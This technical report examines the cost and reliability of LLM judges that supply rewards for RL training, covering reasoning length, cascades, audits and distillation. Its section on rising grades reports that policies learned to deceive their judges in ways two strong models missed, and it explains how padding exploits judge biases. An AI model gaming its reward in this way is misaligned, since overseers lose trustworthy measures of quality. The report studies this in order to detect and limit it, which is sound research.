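Having the judge write 1,000 tokens of reasoning multiplies the compute cost in the running example by 3.5, which is more than judging the answers in a second order or using a panel of three judges. A developer can instead train or prompt the judge to write only 50 or 200 tokens. The benefit of the extra tokens is harder to measure, because most studies test a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, which doesn't show how a policy will respond to that judge over a thousand updates. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, trained judges that reason at different lengths and then used them to train policies.

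### The experiment and its cost

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting, instead of human opinion, as the single standard for both the judges and the policies. This labelling judge scored answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges. These all started as Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The judges without reasoning learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges went through two stages:

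1. They learned to reproduce the labelling judge's written reasoning as well as its scores.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for scores close to the labelling judge's. In practice this mostly fixed malformed output, which fell from 5–10% of verdicts to under 1%.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The labelling judge graded the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts during training, but those grades did not affect the rewards.

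The table converts the reported running times into GPU-hours on the A100, an older chip than the H100. It leaves out the labelling itself.

| Stage | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge copies the labelling judge (2–3 passes) | 8 | 20–30 | 160–240 |
| Reinforcement learning for the judge (100–200 steps) | 32 | 20–40 | 640–1,280 |
| Policy training (1,200 steps), policy's GPUs | 32 | 120 | 3,840 |
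| Policy training (1,200 steps), judge's GPUs | 32 | 120 | 3,840 |

The judge had as many GPUs as the policy during the main run. Including its own training, it used 4,640 to 5,360 GPU-hours, more than the policy did. If the reported batch size of 1,024 counts prompts, as it normally does in the training software used, the run produced about 9.8 million rollouts. On that assumption, the judge used about 390 GPU-hours per million rollouts during the run, including idle time, with one pointwise call per rollout.

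Training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same machines. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take 30 days and about 46,000 GPU-hours. Liu and colleagues therefore kept their pairwise experiment small.

### Similar agreement, different policies

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's scores matched the labelling judge's on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for identical scores and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column of the table shows what happened to the grades the labelling judge gave the policies.

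| Judge | Reasoning tokens | Agreement | Policies' grades during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0 | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0 | 89.7 | Similar decline |
| 8B, low effort | 43 | 79.9 | Worse decline than with medium effort |
| 8B, medium effort | 200 | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, high effort | 982 | 89.3 | Kept rising |
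| 4B, high effort | Not reported | 85.9 | Kept rising |

Among the 8B judges, the first 157 extra tokens raised agreement by 6.1 points, and the next 781 raised it by only 3.4. Judged by agreement alone, medium effort looks like the better use of tokens. The low-effort judge also had a disadvantage unrelated to length, because Liu and colleagues trained it only on cases in which the labelling judge reached the same verdict at low and high effort. That left about 125,000 examples, probably with fewer difficult ones.

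The rubrics in the second row are lists of criteria that the labelling judge wrote for each prompt. When given these rubrics, the 14B judge agreed with the labelling judge slightly more than the best 8B judge did, and nearly four points more than the 4B reasoning judge. The policies trained with the 14B judge still declined, while those trained with the two high-effort judges kept improving.

A likely reason is that the 738 test answers came from other models that hadn't been trained to score well with these judges. Reinforcement learning samples millions of answers from a policy and reinforces the ones that score highly, so it can uncover judge errors that don't show up in a small test set.

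Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but every policy had declined by the end. With judges that didn't reason, Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for moving away from its original version, at four strengths, and none prevented the decline.

Reasoning alone was not enough either. Policies trained with a 1.7B reasoning judge also declined, though less severely than those trained with a 1.7B non-reasoning judge. The original Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without further training, produced only limited gains.

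#### Learning without the labelling judge's reasoning

In one ablation, Liu and colleagues skipped the stage in which the judge copies the labelling judge's reasoning. The judge still wrote its own reasoning, but learned only from rewards for matching the scores. Agreement barely changed for the 4B judge, from 85.9 to 85.1, but fell from 89.3 to 86.0 for the 8B judge. Policies trained with either judge declined in much the same way as those trained with judges that don't reason.

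The high-effort judges' advantage therefore can't come from the length of their reasoning alone. They had also learned how the labelling judge reaches its scores, which matters to anyone who plans to train a model that uses less compute on verdicts alone. Length still mattered, since among the judges that had copied the reasoning, those that copied shorter versions trained weaker policies.

A second group at Meta also found that agreement is a poor guide to training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B policy on problems with answers such as formulas and matrices. They based the reward on whether the policy's answer was equivalent to a known one, and tested three ways of checking this on 168 difficult cases with human labels.

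| Checker | Agreement with human labels | Policy's average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 13.3 |
| Rule-based program | 6.0% | 16.3 |
| Small model trained for checking | 82.7% | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 31.8 |

The small model was right on more than four in five hard cases and agreed with people far more often than the rule-based program did, yet training with its rewards left the policy worse than before. The program's 6% understates its accuracy, because Aggarwal and colleagues chose cases on which it disagreed with another judge. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because gpt-oss-120b is also many times larger than the small model.

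### What the rising grades were worth

Liu and colleagues examined outputs from one of the policies with rising grades and found that it earned them by deceiving the judges. Grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies had discovered a way to deceive the judge. The slow early gains may include real improvement, but we can't tell from an experiment that uses a model in place of human opinion.

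The problem didn't show up on an outside benchmark. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8B policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much larger models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have scored the policy differently. Liu and colleagues rewrote the labelling judge's prompt several times to help it detect the deception, but none of the rewrites worked.

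In the earlier error model, long reasoning reduced the errors specific to the small judge but not those it shares with the labelling judge. When the small judge didn't reason, policies exploited its specific errors, and the labelling judge gave them lower grades. Policies trained with high-effort judges exploited the shared errors instead, which the labelling judge can't detect. Longer reasoning therefore made the small judge agree more closely with gpt-oss-120b, but the rising grades don't prove that the answers got better.

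The study also doesn't show whether longer reasoning reduces a preference for long answers or markdown, because it measured overall agreement instead of individual biases. If the labelling judge has such a preference, a judge that copies it faithfully will have it too.

### Averaging over the possible verdicts

The probability-weighted average score described earlier gets more information from a judge with much less compute, because it takes one output token and no reasoning. The developer needs access to the token probabilities, which a self-hosted judge provides.

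Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this average with the single most likely verdict. They tested four judges, all released in 2024, on two benchmarks of human preferences. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also ran every judge with and without a brief written explanation before the verdict. These are the accuracies for pointwise scoring on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences:

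| Judge | Most likely score, with explanation | Average score, with explanation | Most likely score, no explanation | Average score, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |

For both judges, the combination that used the least compute was also the most accurate. When Wang and colleagues averaged a judge's possible scores, weighted by probability, leaving out the explanation helped in 30 of 40 cases. They reason that an explanation commits the judge to one line of argument, so it puts nearly all the probability on one score and the average adds no information beyond that score. For Llama, the spread of the probabilities was about 40% smaller after an explanation.

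The average also breaks ties. When Llama scored without an explanation, its most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of pairs. The average was higher for the better answer in 69% of those pairs.

When small judges had to name the better of two answers instead of scoring them, they were usually less accurate without an explanation. Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, even with averaging. But GPT-4o was more accurate without one on RewardBench, at 90.5% compared with 88.6%.

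These results date from March 2025. Wang and colleagues used short explanations and judges with no special training in reasoning, and they trained no policies. The 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues is a harder test because every pointwise judge, with or without reasoning, used the probability-weighted average as its reward. Policies trained with the judges that didn't reason still declined. Averaging is worth using whenever the probabilities are available, but it didn't stop policies from exploiting the judge in that experiment.

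### Reasoning only where it helps

A judge can also use its probabilities to decide whether to reason at all. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a pairwise judge that works in this order:

1. It reads both answers and assigns probabilities to "A" and "B" as its first output token.
2. If one is clearly more likely, the judge stops there.
3. If the two are close, and some probability has also gone to unrelated tokens, the software adds a trigger word to the prompt and the judge reasons at length.

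The trigger word comes at the end, so the server can reuse the whole cached prompt. For the 8B version, a verdict took 0.12 seconds without reasoning and 27 seconds with it.

| Test set | Accuracy, never reasons | Accuracy, always reasons | Accuracy, reasons when unsure | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% |
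| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% |

The judge skipped reasoning in 5,687 of 14,632 comparisons. It got 214 of those wrong, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of the 214. Reasoning can also make a verdict worse. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs where one answer is objectively correct, the quick verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong in 18% of cases.

The savings depend heavily on how hard the comparisons are. Rollouts in one group are often close in quality and therefore hard to compare, so the saving in training may be nearer to the 6% on JudgeBench than to the 39% on RewardBench.

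Confidence is also a risky signal when a policy is being trained on the judge's verdicts. The judge skips reasoning when its confidence is high, even if its verdict is wrong. If its quick verdicts strongly favour padded answers, the policy can learn to pad, and the judge will never run the slower reasoning that might have caught the error. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that confident errors escape the check. They tested the judge on fixed sets of answers, with no policy learning to exploit its errors.

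How long the judge reasons can also depend on the content of the case. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3 judges with reasoning on and off. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where the judge has to check individual steps. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy by introducing irrelevant considerations. In the paper's training and test data, the 4B judge used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens with reasoning as without.

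They then trained a small network to switch the judge's reasoning on or off for each pair, based on a numerical summary of the prompt and both answers. On data similar to the network's training data, the judge was at least as accurate as when it reasoned about every pair, and it used about half the compute.

Rollouts drift away from the training data because the policy keeps changing. To prepare for such shifts, Zhang and colleagues give extra weight during training to the cases where the network does worst or uses the most tokens. In one test, the new pairs needed more reasoning tokens than the training pairs. The version that emphasised token-heavy cases stayed within its token budget but lost some accuracy. This test used a different dataset, which may be easier to handle than a policy that adapts to the judge.

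### Choosing a length for a training run

The evidence supports a limit of about 1,000 tokens, because that is the longest setting Liu and colleagues tested. Agreement was still rising at that length, but it may not keep rising beyond it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that when models solve mathematics and coding problems themselves, their accuracy peaks at an intermediate reasoning length. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) criticises judges that follow the same structure for every task, arguing that the best way to reason depends on the task.

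Reducing the reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 200 would lower the running example's cost from $0.098 to $0.042 per rollout. Policies trained with medium effort did worse on average than those trained with high effort, which suggests that shorter reasoning would lead to a worse policy in a long training run. In a short run, the policy has less time to find the judge's mistakes, so 200 tokens may be enough.

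When the budget covers reasoning or more comparisons but not both, reasoning looks like the better choice for a long run. In the running example, a pointwise call with 1,000 tokens of reasoning costs $0.013, and comparing all pairs in one order without reasoning costs $0.014. Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a pairwise judge that didn't reason, and the policy declined severely even though the judge matched the labelling judge's choice 90% of the time. Some of the ranking methods described earlier did well with judges that wrote only a verdict, but the RankBuffer comparison, for example, covered 32,000 rollouts per method, too few to show problems that appear after millions.

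For the same reason, a pilot of 100 steps can't show how long the judge should reason. A developer can start with the shorter setting and, every hundred steps or so, have a judge from a different company grade a sample of rollouts. If the training reward keeps rising while the second judge's grades fall, the policy has probably found a weakness in the training judge, and the developer should stop the run or resume from an earlier checkpoint with longer judge reasoning. People should also read some of the highest-scoring rollouts, because two strong judges missed the deception in this study and the researchers found it by reading.

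## Sending only some rollouts to the expensive judge

A developer can also keep the thorough judge but run it on fewer rollouts. A less compute-intensive reward model scores every rollout, and the judge checks only some of them. How well this works depends on how the training code picks those rollouts, and on whether it uses the judge's verdicts to correct the reward model's other scores.

### Routing by uncertainty

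Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send a comparison to the judge when it looks unlike the cheap model's training data. Their cheap model has 8 billion parameters, reads two answers and returns a preference in one forward pass. They trained it on 6,766 pairs with human preferences, showing each pair in both orders. The judge is DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Each pair of rollouts goes through these steps:

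1. The cheap model turns the pair into a list of 4,096 numbers, φ, and computes a raw preference g, which is positive if it favours the first answer.
2. It computes an uncertainty u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), where Σ is a matrix that summarises the training pairs and λ is a fixed scaling factor. The value is near 1 for a pair that resembles the training data and rises with distance from it.
3. If u is no higher than a threshold, the preference is p = g/u.
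4. If u is above the threshold, the judge reads the pair, and the code turns its verdict into +2 (first answer better), 0 (tie) or −2.

The weaker model judges pairs of familiar answers that are close in quality. Xu and colleagues reason that human preferences are noisy on such pairs, so a stronger judge may not help much.

They trained the policy with RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantages depend only on differences between rewards, so they can be computed from the preferences alone. With K rollouts, the advantage of rollout i is the average of its K − 1 preferences over the others.

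In the hypothetical group below, B is a padded answer. Only the comparison of B with C is uncertain enough to go to the judge. The judge ranks C above B, so −2 replaces B's +0.6.

| Rollout | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Advantage, cheap model only | Advantage with the judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| B (padded) | +1.2 | – | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.73 | −0.13 |
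| C | +0.6 | −0.6 | – | −0.2 | −0.07 | +0.80 |
| D | +0.8 | −0.4 | +0.2 | – | +0.20 | +0.20 |

One verdict turns B from the most reinforced rollout into a slightly discouraged one. It has this much influence because a win always counts as 2, however narrow, while the cheap model's preferences here are between 0.2 and 1.2. B also keeps its +0.4 over D because the cheap model was certain about that pair, so if D is the better answer, the mistake stays in the update.

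### What routing achieved

Xu and colleagues compared their rule with sending the same number of pairs at random. The answers in RM-Bench, one of their two test sets, vary in how elaborately they are written. The more elaborate answer is the better one in its easy pairs and the worse one in its hard pairs.

| Test set | Cheap model only | Judge on uncertain pairs | Judge on random pairs | Judge on all pairs |
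|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (42.5% judged) | 87.3% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench, easy (44.1% judged overall) | 87.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| RM-Bench, same style | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 44.9% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 78.9% |

On RewardBench, routing by uncertainty closed 86% of the gap between the cheap model and the judge, while random routing closed 36%.

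Uncertain pairs also take longer to judge. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to the judge took 609 seconds, 55% of the 1,113 seconds needed to judge them all. If both times include the faster model's 107 seconds, the uncertain pairs took 50% of the time the judge needed for all pairs, and an equal number of random pairs took 43%. Routing by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy in about the same time. Sending 24.1% of pairs by uncertainty took 540 seconds and reached 90.6% accuracy, while sending 42.5% at random took 541 seconds and reached 89.1%.

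The training results are much weaker evidence.

| Policy | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.3% |
| Cheap model only | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| 18.3% of pairs judged, by uncertainty | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| 17.5% of pairs judged, at random | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| 6.4% of pairs judged, at random | 26.5% | 25.7% |

The Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of about two points on either side, so the intervals for 28.1%, 28.5% and 29.8% overlap. Xu and colleagues ran AlpacaEval three times, but they report only one training run per setting. In the last row, a better judge's verdicts replaced 6.4% of the cheap model's preferences, yet the policy scored 1.6 points lower on Arena-Hard than with no judge at all. That replacement shouldn't make the policy worse, so the drop suggests how large the chance differences are.

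The run was also short, at 76 batches (19,456 prompts with four rollouts each), while the policies in the experiment on reasoning length took at least 700 steps to learn to deceive their judge.

The expensive judge apparently read each pair in only one order, so its verdicts could still contain position bias. Six pairs per prompt make 116,736 comparisons, and the 21,363 judge calls are 18.3% of them, the same percentage that the paper gives for routed pairs. The cheap model read each pair in both orders, and the code averaged its preferences.

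A threshold chosen on a benchmark can send a very different share of comparisons to the judge in training. The threshold that sent 42.5% of RewardBench pairs to the judge sent only 9.0% of the training comparisons. The share can also rise during a run, increasing compute use, if the policy's answers drift away from the training data of the lower-compute model. A developer can avoid this by fixing the share and adjusting the threshold to match. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment to stay within the judge's rate limit.

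### When the cheap model isn't cheap

In the running example, judging every pair in both orders with reasoning costs $98,000 per million rollouts through an API. Judging only 18.3% of the pairs this way would reduce that to about $18,000.

The saving is less certain for a developer who hosts the judge. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that reads all 28 pairs in both orders processes 14,000 tokens per rollout, which takes 2 × 8 billion × 14,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. That is slightly more than the reasoning judge in the example uses, which has only 5.1 billion active parameters. The reward model is faster because it generates no text. It would need about 157 H100-hours per million rollouts at 40% utilization. Adding 18.3% of the judge's work would bring the total to between 185 and 706 H100-hours, compared with between 150 and 3,000 for judging everything. Routing therefore saves GPU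 time only if the judge is much larger than the reward model or spends most of its time generating text.

Reading each pair in only one order would halve the reward model's work. A pointwise reward model would do far less work because it reads each rollout once. Xu and colleagues avoided pointwise models because a pointwise model's uncertainty is hard to define. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change any preferences, so two pointwise models can produce different scores but the same preference for every pair.

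### Cascades in 2026

Routing from a cheap judge to an expensive one is often called a cascade. Most recent tests of cascades use finished answers rather than training runs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) paired GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders, and its verdict stood if its averaged probability for one answer reached a threshold. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair without seeing JEV's verdict.

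| Test | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, threshold 0.9 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, threshold 0.9 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Live test on harder pairs, thresholds 0.95 and 0.99 | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

Across the first two rows combined, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the cost. It can beat the stronger judge because the two judges make different mistakes, and JEV's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong. The saving shrinks as the pairs get harder. Since rollouts in a group tend to be hard to compare, a training run may save no more than the cascade did in the last two rows.

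Other cheap judges did worse. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the cheap model agreed with the strong judge on only 34% to 66% of items, and the cascade sent 92% to 100% of items to the strong judge. Li and colleagues also tried Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives each response its own numerical score, and accepted its choice when the scores of the two responses differed by at least 4. That cascade beat GPT-6 by 2.8 points on RewardBench but lost to it by 6.7 points on JudgeBench.

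Developers therefore have to set the threshold using their own data. Li and colleagues recommend running both judges on about 100 labelled pairs. For each candidate threshold, they score every pair +1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the expensive judge is right, and 0 otherwise. If the n scores have mean d and standard deviation s, the threshold passes when d − 1.645s/√n is at least −0.02, so that even a pessimistic estimate puts the loss in accuracy at no more than two percentage points. Of the thresholds that pass, they use the one that sends the fewest pairs to the expensive judge. In simulations, choosing by d alone lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials, compared with about 5% under this stricter rule.

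### Biases the cheap model holds confidently

A router misses confident errors, as does a judge that reasons only when unsure. If the people who labelled the cheap model's training data preferred longer answers, the model learns to score them higher. A moderately padded rollout also resembles the training data, so u stays low and the padded answer wins without the expensive judge checking it.

The RM-Bench results fit this explanation. Routing closed 94% of the gap to the judge on easy pairs, 77% on pairs whose answers were written in the same style, and 60% on hard pairs, where the wrong answer is written more elaborately. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in JEV. When its confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.5% of easy RM-Bench pairs and 7.9% of hard ones. With a threshold of 0.99, routing would have matched GPT-6's accuracy on the hard pairs, but would have sent 76% of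 them to GPT-6.

These tests used fixed answers, but pairs with confident errors should become more common as a policy learns to exploit those errors. Measuring distance from the training data gives some protection, since answers far longer than any in that data should raise u and be sent to the judge, though answers with ordinary padding probably wouldn't.

A cascade cannot correct errors that both judges make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports cascades that matched the best LLM judge on seven test sets at 6% to 47% of its cost, but the paper's subtitle describes the cheap judges as "wrong in the same places".

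### Checking a random fraction and correcting the reward

Random selection doesn't depend on the cheap model's confidence, so every rollout has the same chance of a check. Let f be the cheap score, e the expensive judge's score and p the probability of a check. The reward is:

- f + (e − f)/p if the judge checks the rollout
- f if it doesn't

The corrected reward averages f + p × (e − f)/p = e, which is the expensive judge's reward, however biased f is. Dividing by p scales up the correction on each checked rollout to account for the unchecked ones.

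The correction adds noise. The reward is off by (e − f)(1 − p)/p with probability p, and by −(e − f) with probability 1 − p. The average squared error, which is the added variance, is (e − f)² × (1 − p)/p. Averaged over many rollouts, the added variance is the mean squared gap between the two scores multiplied by (1 − p)/p. That multiplier is 1 at p = 0.5, 4 at p = 0.2 and 9 at p = 0.1.

Statisticians developed this kind of correction for surveys and other studies with expensive labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that uses it to evaluate AI models with many judge predictions and a few human labels. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends it to averages over pairs, the form advantages take when they come from comparisons. These studies estimate a single average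 from many labels, so the noise largely cancels. In training, however, each noisy reward also makes the policy more or less likely to give one particular answer.

#### Why the correction fails under standard GRPO

The correction makes each reward right on average, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which depends on which rollouts the judge checked. In the group from the beginning of the report, the fair scores are 4, 6, 7 and 7. The cheap model gives the padded rollout B an 8 instead of a 6 and scores the others correctly. At p = 0.2, checking B changes its reward from 8 to 8 + (6 − 8)/0.2 = −2.

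| Case | B's reward | B's reward minus the group mean | B's GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair scores | 6 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Judge doesn't check B (80%) | 8 | +1.5 | +1.00 |
| Judge checks B (20%) | −2 | −6 | −1.63 |
| Average of the last two cases | 6 | 0 | +0.47 |

The reward is right on average, but the padded answer still gets almost half of its undeserved advantage because the large correction also raises the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the penalty. A developer can avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation, as in RLOO, or by using the standard deviation of the uncorrected scores, which doesn't depend on the checks.

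#### How much noise training tolerates

Some evidence suggests that random errors do limited damage. *MemReward* (2026) used true rewards for 20% of cases and a small network's predictions for the rest, and the resulting policy scored 2.10 points lower than one trained only on true rewards. With 70% true rewards, the difference was 0.48 points. In another test, flipping half of the predicted rewards at random lowered the average score by only 1.01 points. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards in general, but it does not separate the effects of different kinds of error. A consistent bias should do more harm than random noise of the same size.

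### Mixing the two

Routing adds no sampling noise, but it misses errors that the cheap model makes confidently. Random checks correct every bias on average, but most of their calls go to pairs that the cheap model already gets right. A developer can combine the two methods by giving every pair some chance of a check and uncertain pairs a higher one. The correction still removes bias on average if the code divides each gap by that pair's probability of being checked.

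*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposed collecting more labels where a model is uncertain while keeping the estimate valid. The best probability of checking a case is proportional to the typical size of the gap there, but uncertainty scores can be poor estimates of that size. If a case with a large gap has only a small chance of being checked, dividing by that chance makes the estimate very noisy. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) showed that sampling by uncertainty can therefore be worse than choosing at random, and proposed mixing the uncertainty-based probabilities with a uniform one.

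The table compares four ways to spend the same number of calls, enough to judge 28% of pairs. The cheap model is uncertain about 20% of them. In the first variance column, the gap is typically 2 on uncertain pairs and 0.5 on confident ones. In the second, the gap is typically 1 for both groups, so the uncertainty score is useless. The mean squared gap is 1 in both columns.

| Scheme | Uncertain pairs judged | Confident pairs judged | Added variance, useful uncertainty score | Added variance, useless score |
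|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28% | 28% | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| All uncertain pairs, plus a 10% audit | 100% | 10% | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| In proportion to the expected gap | 70% | 17.5% | 1.29 | 3.86 |
| Halfway between random and proportional | 49% | 22.75% | 1.51 | 2.92 |

Sending every uncertain pair to the expensive judge, as a standard router does, leaves too few calls for the other pairs. The halfway scheme loses little when the uncertainty score is good and avoids most of the damage when it isn't. It is a sensible default for a training run because the score is likely to become less reliable as the policy changes. No published run appears to have tested this scheme as a source of rewards.

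A developer who doesn't want the extra noise can keep ordinary routing and use a small random audit only as a warning. In the running example, checking 1,000 random pairs in both orders costs $28. If the gap between the two judges has a standard deviation of 1, the audit measures the average gap to within about 0.03. The audit is useful for comparing kinds of pairs, such as those where the cheap model chose the longer answer and those where it chose the shorter one. If the expensive judge overturns the cheap model much more often when it chose the longer answer, the cheap model has a length bias that the expensive judge doesn't share.

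The audit should run from the first training step to the last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), policies trained on a scalar copy of an expert's scores began to exploit it within 200 steps every time. The paper also warns that the correlation between two models' raw scores can mislead if one systematically favours certain groups, so comparing how they rank rollouts within a group is safer. The audited pairs can later be used to train the cheap model.

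### Skipping groups that barely differ

If all eight rollouts in a group deserve the same reward, the correct advantages are zero, so the group doesn't need the expensive judge, whose 56 calls can only add noise. Skipping the judge for 30% of groups would reduce the cost in the running example from $98,000 to about $69,000 per million rollouts.

Researchers have mostly studied this for tasks with checkable answers, where a group teaches nothing if every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong. Their methods differ in when they decide:

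- **Before generation.** GRESO uses a prompt's past rewards to predict whether its next group will be uninformative. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it needs up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts with no loss of quality. Such predictions work less well when the difficulty of the prompts changes quickly.
- **After a few rollouts.** The method in *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) can classify most groups after two to four rollouts. It saved about 22% of rollouts, but with an "abandonment loss" of 8.6% from useful groups that it dropped by mistake.
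- **Partway through the rollouts.** *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a group of software agents if their first actions are nearly identical, measured by the number of edits that would turn one sequence into another. Open-ended answers can use different words and still be equally good, so this test probably wouldn't transfer well.
- **After the rewards arrive.** DAPO, a training algorithm, drops groups with identical rewards from the update. This saves no judging, because the judge has already scored them.

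An AI judge makes the decision harder because it rarely gives equally good answers identical scores. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), which uses a few pilot rollouts to find informative prompts, names noisy and learned rewards as its most immediate open problem. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training models for professional work, measures this noise by having the judge score the same answers repeatedly. Subtracting the variance between repeated scores from the variance within a group gives an estimate of the variance due to differences the judge would find again. If the scores in a group have a variance of 0.5 and noise accounts for 0.4, only 0.1 comes from such differences.

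To limit calls to the expensive judge, the developer has to use the cheap model's scores to decide which groups to skip, which brings back the problem of confident errors. A cheap model that overrates padding may give a weak, padded answer the same score as a good, concise one. The group then looks uniform, and the code skips a comparison that would have taught the policy to be concise. A random audit should therefore include some skipped groups. If the expensive judge consistently finds clear winners in them, the skipping rule is discarding useful training data.

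## Training a cheap reward model on the expensive judge's verdicts

Unlike routing, distillation takes the expensive judge out of the training loop. The judge labels a fixed set of answer pairs, a smaller model learns to reproduce its verdicts, and the smaller model then scores every rollout. The expensive judge or panel is usually called the teacher, and the smaller model the student.

Labelling 100,000 pairs in both orders with three judges takes 600,000 calls. Judging a million rollouts directly with the same panel takes 21 million, or 35 times as many. The procedure has six steps:

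1. Choose prompts and answers to label, including recent rollouts.
2. Collect a verdict from every judge in both orders.
3. Combine the verdicts on each pair into one label.
4. Train the student on the labels.
5. Validate the student on groups of rollouts from prompts it hasn't seen.
6. Repeat with new rollouts as the policy changes.

### Choosing the pairs

*JudgeLM* is an early example of the method. Its developers collected answers to 105,000 questions from 11 open models, paired them at random and had GPT-4 score both answers in each pair. They spent about $4,000 on 100,000 training examples, or four cents each.

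Rollouts in one group are usually closer in quality than answers from different models, so a student meant for GRPO should learn mainly from pairs from the same group. A group of eight splits into four pairs that use each rollout once, so 25,000 groups provide 100,000 pairs. Some pairs should include longer or more heavily formatted answers than the policy currently writes, in case it starts writing them during training.

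The number of labels a student needs depends on its size. The table shows how often JudgeLM students agreed with GPT-4, before the developers added any measures against bias.

| Student | 3,500 labels | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.9% | 78.9% | 81.4% | 83.7% |
| 13B | 80.6% | 83.2% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| 33B | 85.4% | 87.5% | 88.8% | 90.1% |

The 33B student did better with 3,500 labels than the 7B student did with 100,000. However, labelling uses compute only once, while a larger student uses more compute on every rollout, so a smaller student with more labels is better suited to a long run.

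*Codifying the Judge* (2026) avoids a separate judge call for each pair by synthesizing 80 programs once, which can then label any number of pairs. A 3B scalar reward model trained on 20,000 pairs labelled this way scored about four points higher on RewardBench than one trained on the GPT-4 labels supplied with the same data. Those GPT-4 labels came with older datasets, including JudgeLM's, so the comparison doesn't show that programs could replace a current panel.

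### Turning six verdicts into one label

Running three judges on each pair in both orders produces six verdicts. When the verdicts conflict, the developer can drop the pair, count it as a tie, or use the average as a soft label (a number between 0 and 1).

| Verdicts for answer A | Drop conflicts | Count conflicts as ties | Keep the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 6 | Dropped | 0.5 | 0.83 |
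| 4 of 6 | Dropped | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 of 6 | Dropped | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dropping pairs on which the verdicts conflict can waste most of the labelling budget. If each judge picks the better answer 73% of the time in either order, and the six verdicts are independent, all six agree on only 15% of pairs. Each usable label then takes about 40 calls. Real judges share errors and would agree more often, but the remaining pairs would still be mostly easy, whereas the student will have to rank close pairs.

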